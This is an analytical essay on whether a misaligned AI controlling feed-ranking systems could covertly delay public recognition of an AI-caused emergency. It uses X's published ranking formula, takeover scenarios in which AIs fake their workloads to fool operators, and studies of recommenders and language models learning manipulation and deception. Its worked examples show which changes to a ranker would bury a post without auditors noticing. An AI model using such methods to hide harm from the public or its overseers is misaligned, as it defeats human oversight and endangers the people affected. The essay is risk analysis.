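# Ranking algorithms and covert control over which crises people notice

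## The question and the argument behind it

A ranking system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees in a feed, on a search page or in a list of recommendations. Facebook, Google and TikTok all run such systems, because each holds far more material than anyone could look through, and most people look only at what comes first. Social scientists have spent more than a decade measuring whether the order changes what people do, feel and worry about. People who write about the risks of advanced AI also ask whether an AI system that controlled the ranking could keep the public from recognising an emergency that AI had caused until it was too late to respond well.

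The nearest real cases are more ordinary. On 9 August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, a black teenager, and residents protested. Four days later the police appeared in armoured vehicles, with snipers pointing guns at the crowd. In *How News Flows on Social Media*, an excerpt from her 2017 book, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci recalls that posts about Ferguson filled her Twitter feed, which still showed posts in order of time. Her Facebook feed instead showed her the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity stunt in which people poured cold water over their heads. When she tried to force Facebook into chronological order, she found that some of her friends were posting about Ferguson there too.

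Zuckerman (2014), in *Self-segregation on social networks and the implications for the Ferguson, MO story*, cites figures that the trade publication Digiday got from the analytics firm SimpleReach. People posted roughly eight times as many stories about Ferguson to Facebook as stories about the Ice Bucket Challenge, yet each topic got about 3.5 million "referrals" between 7 and 20 August. Zuckerman takes a referral to be an appearance on someone's screen, and infers that Facebook promoted the average ice-bucket story eight times as heavily as the average Ferguson story. In web analytics, however, a referral usually means a click through to the publisher's site. If SimpleReach was counting clicks, some of the difference may reflect which stories people wanted to open. An internal document that Facebook released in 2016, after a leak, is better evidence. According to Tufekci, it showed that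 ice-bucket posts overwhelmed the feed in August 2014 while posts about Ferguson trailed.

Tufekci says clearly that nobody at Facebook planned this. The feed favoured posts with many likes, and few people want to click "Like" under news of a teenager's death. Zuckerman adds two explanations that have less to do with software: many white users had few black friends, and people avoid raising divisive subjects in front of friends who may disagree. The Pew Research Center also attributed the gap to both the platforms' designs and users' behaviour. The Ferguson case therefore makes it plausible that ranking can keep a story from people whose friends are posting it, but it does not show how much of the gap ranking caused.

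News of a disaster can also spread slowly without ranking algorithms delaying it. In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, began drawing its tap water from the Flint River, and about 100,000 residents eventually drank and washed in contaminated water. *Searching for News* (Matsa, Mitchell and Stocking, 2017) used Google search data to track public interest week by week. Searches in Flint for news about the water nearly quadrupled by August 2014, before the city issued its first warning. That October, General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because of high chloride levels. In March 2015, city tests of one family's tap found lead at nearly 27 times the federal action threshold. National searches did not rise until January 2016, about twenty months after the switch. Twitter users posted about 7,000 messages on the crisis in 2014, 92,000 in 2015 and 2.1 million in the first half of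 2016. Matsa and colleagues treat this as a familiar pattern, in which attention starts locally and can take months or longer to become national. A claim that ranking delayed a story therefore needs evidence of a delay beyond what this pattern would produce.

### Terms

Exposure means that an item appears on a person's screen, whether or not they read it. Salience is how important a person considers an issue, not what they think should be done about it. More coverage does not guarantee more interest. In January and February 2015, the news outlets that Matsa and colleagues followed ran an average of 12 stories a week on Flint's water, up from one a week, but searches did not meaningfully rise.

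Public recognition occurs when enough people know of an emergency, and know that others know, for collective action to start. A Flint resident who searched Google about brown water in 2014 may have learned something, but her neighbours did not learn that she was worried. Personal feeds also leave people unsure what others know. When Turkish television ignored the Gezi Park protests in 2013, Tufekci writes, everyone could see that it was ignoring them, and people marched to the stations to demand coverage. A Facebook user, by contrast, cannot see anyone else's feed, so she cannot tell whether a story is missing for everybody or only for her.

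Covert control is deliberate steering of what people see that neither users nor the operator's overseers know about. Ferguson was not a case of it, because nobody deliberately steered what people saw. A dispute from January 2026 comes closer. Shortly after American investors took over TikTok's US business, users accused the app of suppressing videos about immigration raids and about Renee Good and Alex Pretti, both shot dead in Minneapolis that month. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), a study by eight academics, compared posts that mentioned the shootings with posts that mentioned "recipe" or "oscar". All of them fell to almost zero on 25 January and then recovered, which fits TikTok's explanation of a server outage and does not fit political censorship. The study could not rule out smaller interventions, such as the quiet demotion of a few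 posts. One of the academics, Benjamin Guinaudeau, says in Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) that without more data from the company, subtle changes to the recommendations are "nearly impossible to detect". Even if the users had been right, the new owners they accused would have known about the suppression because they had ordered it, whereas under covert control by an AI the owners would not know either.

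An AI-caused emergency is serious and growing harm caused by what AI systems do, whether or not anyone intended it. This is wider than "loss of control", which Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. An AI system could cause an emergency while its operator could still switch it off, if the operator had not noticed the harm or did not want to stop. Their paper, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, grades the danger from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (corrective measures fail and harm occurs at scale). They expect loss of control to develop gradually. If so, signs of trouble would appear while early recognition could still help.

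There are several ways to keep people from knowing about a harm, and discussions of "censorship" tend to run them together:

- **Deleting** an item removes it. The person who posted it can usually find out, because the post is gone or the link is dead.
- **Demoting** an item lowers its place or reach and leaves it where it was. Anyone with the link can still read it. The poster sees only that few people responded. Tufekci found that her students took this for indifference, since Facebook does not tell people who saw their posts.
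- **Burying** an item means promoting so much other material that few people reach it. Nobody has to touch the item itself. The ice-bucket videos had this effect in 2014, without anyone intending it.
- **Persuading** people that a report is false works on readers who have already seen it. It requires somebody to make a claim, which others can then check and dispute.

Demotion and burial can produce exactly the same feed, since raising every other item lowers the one left alone, but an investigator would find the traces in different places. The worry about ranking concerns these two methods. An AI could combine them with deletion or false claims, but it would then lose much of what makes ranking hard to detect.

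### Where the worry comes from

People who write about AI takeover, in which AI systems take power from humans, have a particular reason to care whether humans notice things together. Holden Karnofsky gives that reason in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asks whether AI systems could win if they turned on people, and sets aside why they would. His answer does not require AI that is cleverer than humans. Using figures adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that it takes 10^30 computing operations to train the first system able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, and 10^14 operations per second to run it. The computation used in training would therefore be enough to run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. This means the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for a year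 each, equal to something like 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario are vulnerable because they run on servers. If it became "obvious to everyone" that they were trying to defeat humanity, he writes, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers stand. The AIs therefore need time to acquire property that humans cannot easily reach. Until then they mostly behave well, or set up "fakery" so that a company sees its AI working hard on profitable tasks while the same machines do something else. Karnofsky guesses that there would be warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, because in civil wars and revolutions people go from not fighting to fighting quite suddenly, once they see a chance to act together and succeed.

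The argument never mentions feeds, search engines or ranking. The Cold Takes essay says that "defeat" does not mean making people less informed. It lists misinformation and propaganda among concerns that are real but would not by themselves have drawn Karnofsky away from work on global poverty. He comes closest to the subject in a Cold Takes overview of his writing on AI, which includes persuading and manipulating humans among the things a dangerous AI might do.

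The alignment researcher Paul Christiano comes closer in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). He describes a world in which people depend on AI systems to understand what is going on, and other AI systems do most of the work of catching AI that misbehaves. People in that world would struggle to notice a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, especially if many systems failed at once. But his list of what AI will be running by then includes factories, data centres, code, litigation, trading and war, and leaves out the media.

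Karnofsky's AIs fake their workload and Christiano's write false logs, in both cases to fool the people who operate them. Ranking would instead influence everyone else. It may not matter what everyone else believes, since a few engineers who knew the truth might be able to turn off the servers without any public alarm. But a shutdown could be very costly and might require several companies and governments to act together, which they may be slow to do while voters and customers see nothing wrong. This argument seems plausible for a large emergency but weak for a small one.

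### The six premises

The argument about ranking therefore has to go beyond what Karnofsky and Christiano claim. Written out, it needs six premises:

1. **An AI controls ranking.** A misaligned AI can change what a large share of the public sees, on enough platforms to matter.
2. **Ranking changes what people notice and think important.** It has to affect salience as well as clicks and time spent.
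3. **Partial suppression is enough to slow the news.** The AI cannot remove every mention, so reducing exposure must hold back the story's spread.
4. **The suppression goes unnoticed.** Users, journalists, outside researchers and the company's own engineers all miss it for as long as it needs to last.
5. **Other routes do not carry the news in time.** Television, rival platforms, phone calls and people's own eyes all fail to make up the difference.
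6. **The delay changes the outcome.** People who learned sooner could have done something useful that people who learn later cannot.

The argument depends on all six premises. If they hold, an AI could make an emergency worse by controlling what people see, without lying. Ferguson gives some support to premises 2 and 3. It counts against premise 5, because Twitter carried the story and cable news had picked it up by 11 August, two days after the shooting.

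The argument needs all six premises to be true, so its conclusion can be unlikely even when each premise is likely. If the premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, the chance that all six are true is 0.7^6, or about 0.12. At 0.9 each, it is about 0.53. One weak premise can lower the chance as much as several middling ones, since five premises at 0.9 and one at 0.2 also give about 0.12. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured the actual probabilities.

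They are also misleading because the premises are not independent. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of premise 1 by the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, then by the probability of premise 3 given both, and so on. An AI capable enough to take over ranking on several platforms would probably be good at hiding what it did there, and might interfere with other routes too. If premise 1 has a probability of 0.7 and each later premise rises to 0.9 once the earlier ones are true, the probability that all six are true is about 0.41. If each premise has a probability of 0.7 and we assume nothing about how they depend on one another, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.7.

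Dependence between premises can also lower the total, most likely in the case of premises 3 and 4. Heavier suppression would slow a story more but leave more evidence for an auditor to find, and suppression light enough to escape notice may not slow the story much. The argument works only if some level of suppression can have a meaningful effect without being detected.

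## How a ranking system decides what people see

How much an AI could suppress through a feed depends on how the feed works. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest to study because it has published much of its ranking code, although it isn't where most people get their news. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 53 per cent of American adults got news from social media at least sometimes, and that 38 per cent regularly got news on Facebook, 35 per cent on YouTube and 12 per cent on X. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for the same year found that more Americans had got news from social media and video networks in the previous week (54 per cent) than from television (50 per cent) or from news sites and apps (48 per cent). Fewer had used chatbots for news. Other platforms use their own models and settings, so X's numbers don't apply to them, but most large feeds follow roughly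 the same steps.

### Gathering and filtering posts

X (2026) describes its default feed, "For You", in the README file that accompanies its code. When someone loads the feed, the system first collects candidate posts from two main sources. A program called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those by accounts the person follows. A second program, Phoenix, looks for posts by accounts the person doesn't follow.

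Phoenix cannot examine every post in detail, so it uses a shortcut. One neural network turns the person's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists together, number by number, and adds up the results:

u · p = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₙpₙ

The posts with the highest totals become candidates for ranking. A stranger's post with a low total will probably never be ranked, even if the person would have found it interesting.

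*A Like Is Worth 0.5* uses AI to help trace a request through the much larger body of code that X published in August 2026. By that account, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares in case some posts fail a later check.

Before scoring posts, the system removes duplicates, old posts, the viewer's own posts, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts that contain muted words or come from blocked or muted accounts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the August code, gives the age limit as 48 hours, whereas *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes different limits for different sources. Either way, a warning that few people notice at first will soon be too old to show, and somebody has to post it again, which matters for slow emergencies such as the one in Flint.

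### Predicting reactions and adding them up

The remaining posts go to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. X adapted its transformer from Grok-1, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released openly. The model uses a record of what the viewer has liked, replied to and shared to estimate how likely that viewer is to have each kind of reaction to a post. The May 2026 README names fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, blocking the author and reporting the post. The August code has about sixty predictions.

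According to the README, X has also removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb from the system. If so, no programmer has specified that contaminated water matters more than football. The model learns from people's past behaviour, so it will probably predict that someone who ignored earlier warnings is unlikely to engage with the next one.

The system then combines the predictions into one number:

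score = Σ wᵢ × P(reactionᵢ)

Here P(reactionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this viewer will react in a particular way, and wᵢ is the weight X gives to that reaction. X published its weights on 13 August. Antipov lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it elsewhere. The negative weights are much larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for clicking "Not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

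Many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note the next day explaining the mistake. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and the average predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a small weight would make reports irrelevant. The engineers also wrote that a negative reaction affects ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore affect the post's ranking less than many users fear. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that mass reports could still influence moderation or other systems outside the formula.

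### Adjusting the order

After calculating the weighted sum, X reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author so that a busy account does not fill the feed. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on towards a minimum of 25 per cent. The multiplier is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of that author's posts already counted.

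Posts by accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score. Original posts by people who follow the viewer back get a bonus that raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20. If a post has fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers, the system may lift it to around fifteenth place, but it lifts only one such post at a time. A final step spreads out similar posts. During a crisis, when many people post about the same thing, that step could push some of the reports down.

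A separate set of rules determines whether the system shows a post, puts it behind a warning or drops it. The system applies 26 more checks to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow than to posts from accounts they do. One of these is a spam filter that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this leads to more mistakes. A post can therefore be shown to its author's followers but hidden from everyone else.

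Some of these rules concern particular subjects or situations. The August code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations to comply with electoral law. Antipov also found a label called FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY, which puts posts behind a warning and keeps them out of the home feed. The label is not evidence that X has misused it, but somebody with the right access could use it to keep a post out of feeds without building a new tool.

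Finally, the system adds advertisements and suggested accounts to follow. It may also move ordinary posts so that advertisements do not appear beside material that advertisers dislike. News of a disaster could plausibly count as such material, so the system might move it for commercial reasons after the ranking is finished.

### Three invented posts

Suppose one viewer's feed has three candidate posts: a joke about a dog, an argument about football, and a nurse's report that tap water is making people in her town ill. The table below uses X's weights with invented probabilities and leaves out all other reactions.

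| Predicted reaction | Weight | Dog joke | Football argument | Water report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| **Score** | | **0.188** | **0.217** | **0.234** |

The water report's score is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.16 − 0.0864, or about 0.234. It ranks first even though the viewer is five times as likely to like the dog joke. Grim news can rank high under this formula because a viewer who would never "like" a report of poisoning may still send it to a relative. This improves on the Facebook feed of 2014, at least if people do share such reports and the model predicts that they will.

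Several small changes would put the report last:

| Change | Dog joke | Football argument | Water report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.188 | 0.217 | 0.234 |
| Weight on copying the link falls from 20 to 5 | 0.158 | 0.202 | 0.114 |
| Viewer does not follow the nurse (report's score × 0.75) | 0.188 | 0.217 | 0.175 |
| Model gives the water report a 1-in-5,000 chance of being reported | 0.188 | 0.217 | 0.187 |

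Cutting the weight on copied links to hide the water report would also change the order of posts on every subject for every user. X's staff would probably notice the effect on sharing.

The 0.75 multiplier is already part of X's system, and it can push the nurse's report down without anyone intending harm. If the nurse and the viewer follow each other, the reply bonus adds 15 × 0.02, or 0.30, and her post scores 0.534, about three times its score for a viewer who does not follow her. With these numbers, news of the water would reach the nurse's friends much more easily than strangers in another state would receive it. A secret multiplier applied only to posts about the water would work the same way as the existing discount, and any value below about 0.8 would put the report last in this example.

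The change in the last row comes from the trained model's predictions, with no new weight or multiplier. If the model began to predict that one viewer in 5,000 would report the post, the score would fall by 234 × 0.0002, or about 0.047. An engineer who looked at the settings would find nothing different. The prediction could also be accurate, since some people do report alarming posts that they believe to be false.

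A real feed has thousands of candidates instead of three, so cutting a post's score by 25 per cent does not necessarily cut its views by 25 per cent. A post that scored far above the rest might lose no views, while one that was barely among the 50 selected could disappear from that viewer's feed.

### Search pages and trending lists

A search engine also ranks items, but it starts from a user's query. It finds pages that match the words and orders them by signs of relevance and quality, such as links from other sites. Somebody in Flint who typed "brown water" in 2014 already suspected a problem. Demoting a result could keep that person from learning the cause, but someone might not think to search at all if a feed demoted posts about the water. One company may run both kinds of ranking. For example, *the algorithm*, X's older code repository, has one ranking model for its search index and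 a larger one for choosing posts in the home timeline.

Trending lists rank topics instead of individual posts. They usually favour a sudden rise over steady volume, so a subject that goes from 100 posts an hour to 2,000 may appear while one that stays at 10,000 does not. This puts slow emergencies at a disadvantage. Where a platform shows everyone in a country the same list, people can see from it that others have noticed a topic too, which they cannot learn from a personal feed. Removing one topic from a trending list could therefore delay public recognition more than demoting the same number of posts. It would also be easier to detect, since people can compare what they see.

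### What X has published, and what the code can show

X has a mixed record of publishing its code. Twitter first released some of it in 2023, a few months after Musk bought the company. Messing, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, called that release "highly redacted" and incomplete. According to Social Media Today, the regular updates Musk promised never came, though the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* records one early change to the published weights. The same analysis warns that published weights soon go out of date because platforms often adjust them.

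PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised to release the new ranking code within seven days and again every four weeks. X published it about ten days later. The company claimed that the code reflected the system then in use, but the release did not appear to include the weights, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. Without the weights, an outsider could see that the formula multiplied probabilities by weights but could not work out which post would rank highest.

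X's next major update, which the README dates to 15 May, almost four months after the January release, added a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone could run from start to finish. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale called it "a toy" and judged that the model X uses is almost certainly at least ten times larger in every respect. Running the small model shows how the parts fit together, but not what score X's own model would give a particular post.

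On 15 July, Musk made the much larger promise that X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review, and that outside reviewers would check that the public code matched the code on X's servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026).

The release of 13 August went some way towards this. It was 10 to 15 times larger than the one before and included the weights, the visibility rules and the code for training Phoenix. However, Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it said spammers could exploit them. An unsigned inventory of the code, *What's missing*, also lists Phoenix's trained parameters, the instructions given to the content classifiers,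 the advertising auction and several numerical cut-offs as missing. The inventory is a weak source, but it agrees with Kumari that important parts of the system remain private.

The promise of outside verification also seems unfulfilled. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X let researchers see the code before the release, and they trained and ran the Phoenix scorer themselves. This is X's own account, and Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub* that the company did not name the researchers. Even if accurate, the account shows only that the published code works. To find out whether X uses that code, a reviewer would need access to the live system, for instance to run a sample of recorded requests through both versions and compare the scores.

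In the case of the invented posts, anyone who compared two honest releases could spot a lower weight on copied links or a multiplier for posts about water, but not a higher predicted chance of a report, because that prediction comes from trained parameters that X has not published. Researchers who train Phoenix on other data will get different parameters.

The published code may not match the settings X uses live. Some of the values that help small accounts depend on which experimental group a user is in, so one published number may not apply to everyone. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also describes a mechanism that can withhold posts from a fixed percentage of post-and-viewer pairs so that X can run experiments. The published percentage is zero, but an outsider reading the code cannot tell whether it is zero on X's servers today.

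X's "Under the Hood" report, which it began testing in August, gives eligible users another way to check whether a label has limited the visibility of their account or posts. According to Tesla Mag's *Vos posts X sont-ils bridés ?*, it has also listed the affected posts since 30 October, but only when they make up less than 5 per cent of what the user posted in that period. The nurse could use Under the Hood to find out whether X had labelled her report, but it would show no label if the model had simply given her report a low score.

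Published code can also become outdated without any change to the formula. Musk has announced a new model to predict how long people will look at a post, and another to find posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not disclosed how much these models will influence ranking, or whether every user's feed already uses them.

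## Whether an AI could come to control ranking

X's feed already depends on an AI model, but premise 1 requires a misaligned AI that can change what a large share of the public sees. Whether one could gain that ability depends on what sort of AI does the ranking. A platform may use a model that only predicts how people will react to a post, or it may train its ranker on whether people keep coming back. It may also have a general language model read and score the posts, or let AI agents write and test the ranking code, as several companies now do.

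### Models that predict reactions

The model that scores posts on X can rank news of an emergency lower in the feed if people ignored similar news before, but it isn't trained on anything about the emergency itself. Posts about a leak at a chemical plant run by AI would get the same score as posts about a leak at an ordinary plant if people reacted to them in the same way.

Even a model like this may have an incentive to change its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender could predict its users more accurately by improving its predictions or by changing the users so that they are easier to predict. They call any change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes "auto-induced distributional shift". In a news feed, this could happen because people grow more interested in whatever they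 see, or because those who dislike it leave.

Training a model only on old records does not reward it for changing people later, so it does not encourage the model to learn how. Krueger and his co-authors call the incentive to cause such changes "hidden" and warn that a change in the training method can reveal it. They tested this with a simple game in which one of two options gives a learner half a point more now but takes away a whole point in the next round. A learner rewarded only for the current round should always take the half-point, and ordinary learners nearly always did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now gave up the half-point for the later gain, although the reward was unchanged. Learners that happened to do this scored better over time, so the selection kept them. One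 common algorithm, Q-learning, did the same in three of five runs without this selection.

In a toy news recommender, Krueger and colleagues found that selecting learners in this way produced accurate predictions sooner, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. They had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the drift they found is not evidence of how much real readers change. As one remedy, they tried moving the learners between groups of users, so that no learner gained from changes it had caused. This worked in the games but not in the news simulation.

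### Rankers trained on long-run behaviour

Some platforms deliberately reward their rankers for users' long-run behaviour. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube ranker that uses reinforcement learning, so it learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward over time. Its reward comes from what a user does over a whole session. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has also deployed rewards for long-run engagement. One of them rewards the system when people start using Pinterest for things outside their established interests. There may be good reasons to want that, but it rewards the system for a change in its users.

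*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines the risk of "user tampering", in which a recommender manipulates a user's opinions through its suggestions to get more engagement later. Under the paper's test, a ranker exploits user tampering if it makes some recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations could not change what people like.

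One of their simulated users, a left-wing reader, clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Suppose that each right-wing article she sees annoys her and raises her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 5 percentage points (an invented figure), up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. If a ranker with 30 articles to show her chose only left-wing ones, it would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If it showed her seven right-wing articles first, it would get 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18. A ranker that counted only the next click would never show her a right-wing article, because she is always more likely to click on a left-wing one. With these numbers, starting with seven right-wing articles gets more clicks only when the reward covers more than 13 articles in all.

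Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system on five simulated readers and three news sources. With left-wing readers, it learned to use roughly the first quarter of its 30 recommendations to identify their views, then show mostly right-wing articles until about halfway, and left-wing articles after that. With right-wing readers, it swapped the two kinds of article. It did not use this strategy on the centrist reader, who could not be polarised in this simulation.

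A much cruder ranker did about as well. It recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck to the source with the most clicks per article. So the manipulation gained little, yet the Q-learning system learned to manipulate users every time the researchers retrained it. This is worrying if real users resemble the simulated ones, but Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing articles polarise people, and they call their simulation highly abstracted.

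Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to estimate such changes before a platform deploys a ranker, and to penalise them in training. This requires some idea of what people would have liked otherwise. Carroll and his co-authors use two stand-ins: what users liked at the start, and what they would have come to like if they had seen random items. The ranker then tries to maximise

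E[r(now) + ν₁ r(start) + ν₂ r(random)]

Here E is the expected value, and r is how much the user values the items she picks, judged by her present tastes, her starting tastes, or the tastes she would have had after random recommendations. ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the stand-ins count. The table shows the results for simulated users, with all three terms weighted equally.

| Ranker | Present tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes after random items | Sum |
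|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Next click only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next click only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run ranker without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users ended up picking items that had slightly negative value by their starting tastes. The penalty prevented most of this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a related limit on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences compared with a baseline. Somebody still has to choose the baseline, and the right one may depend on the person's culture and stage of life.

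Carroll and his co-authors designed their simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives some evidence from real users. It reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign as part of a content-moderation effort meant to do social good. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign, and the changes in their feeds and engagement outlasted it. The experiment shows that a ranker can make a temporary change in behaviour last, though not that a ranker started such a change to make its users more predictable.

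Users may also resist a ranking system's influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show mathematically that people who know a recommendation system is influencing them can limit the drift in their opinions by consuming less of what it recommends. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) applies a similar model to social networks. This defence does not help much against suppression, because readers cannot discount an article they were never shown.

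A ranker trained on long-run behaviour could therefore hold back news of an emergency. If people who read about poisoned water close the app and stay away for a week, the ranker will learn to show such news less. If worry keeps them scrolling, it will learn to show more. But this would be a side effect of training for retention, and it would happen whether or not AI had caused the emergency. Engineers who noticed could change the reward, and the ranker would not try to stop them.

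### Language models that read posts

X's feed model is derived from Grok but is still a reaction predictor, because it learns from what users did. X uses Grok itself to judge whether posts break its rules. A general language model can tell what a post is about, including whether it blames an AI system for something, and selective suppression would require that ability. The model would also need a reason to suppress posts selectively, which could come from its training.

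Two sets of simulations show how training on people's reactions can make language models deceptive. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to pick out those users and behaved properly with everyone else. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for engagement on a simulated social network. Engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent, despite explicit instructions to stay truthful.

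These models wrote text, and a model that only scores posts has fewer ways to mislead anyone. The bad behaviour was also a way to get approval or engagement, which the researchers had rewarded. Neither result shows a model forming its own plan about what the public should know, but both show that it can be hard to predict what a model will learn from a reward that looks harmless.

### Agents that write ranking code

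An AI that writes the ranking code could influence every feed without scoring posts itself. Wang and colleagues describe a system at YouTube in which two agents, built on Google's Gemini models, share a journal of past experiments. One agent runs every five minutes to propose changes to the ranking model, start training runs or score the results on recorded data. The other runs once a day and chooses which candidates to test on live users and which tests to stop. A typical proposal changes about ten lines in a model definition of about a thousand, much as a human engineer's would.

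The agents can also rewrite the reward. They search the logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and then propose new rules for what the ranker should count as success. In the example of the nurse's water report, this would be like letting an AI choose the weights and which reactions to include. Wang and his co-authors report several launches at YouTube and say that the system can "autonomously generate, train, and deploy" changes.

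People still choose the metrics that the agents try to raise, and they set guardrails, such as a rule that another metric may not rise by more than 1 per cent. Such a guardrail limits the overall effect of a change but does not show how the change treats a single news story, so somebody would have to check that separately. The YouTube system partly resembles the selection procedure that Krueger's team tested, because it keeps the candidates that do best with live users, and a candidate might do best by changing its users in a way that raises the metric. However, Krueger's procedure also copied the learners' trained parameters, while the agents at YouTube select code and settings.

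Meta gives its agent less freedom. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that proposes experiments, runs them over days or weeks, and works around most failures without asking for help. The agent works only on the code that ranks advertisements. Engineers approve its access and computing budget in advance, and people make the final decisions. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes a system that writes the low-level code that runs models efficiently on different chips. Neither system decides which news appears on Facebook. But Meta reports that three engineers using REA proposed improvements to eight models, when each model used to need two engineers. If that became normal, fewer people would know any one model well.

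Other developers want to delegate more. In *RecEvolve* (2026), agents continuously improve a live retrieval model, the part of a recommender that finds the items to be ranked. Its developers want a closed loop in which humans remain as "strategic observers and high-level innovators". *EvoRec* (2026) is a research framework for recommenders that improve themselves "without human intervention". Developers have an interest in making their tools sound autonomous, so they may exaggerate. Still, AI agents have already changed ranking systems that people use.

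### Owners and governments

No deployed ranker is known to have a goal like hiding an emergency. The rankers maximise predicted reactions or retention, and the agents try to raise metrics that people chose. If news of an emergency were deliberately hidden from a feed, an owner or a government would be much more likely to be responsible than the software.

Governments can already influence what a platform recommends on a particular subject. For example, X has a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections because of electoral law. Platform owners may also have their own motives, especially when one company both builds AI and runs a platform. Google makes Gemini and owns YouTube, and Elon Musk controls both X and the developer of Grok. If an AI system made by one of these companies caused an emergency, the company would have an ordinary commercial reason to keep the story quiet and would not need a misaligned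 AI to do so.

This objection seems right about the present. The reply rests on the prediction that companies will keep handing over more of the work until AI systems write the ranking code, design the rewards, run the tests and check one another's changes. By then, a misaligned AI could have the access that an engineering team has today. Meta already says it wants to extend its agent to new domains.

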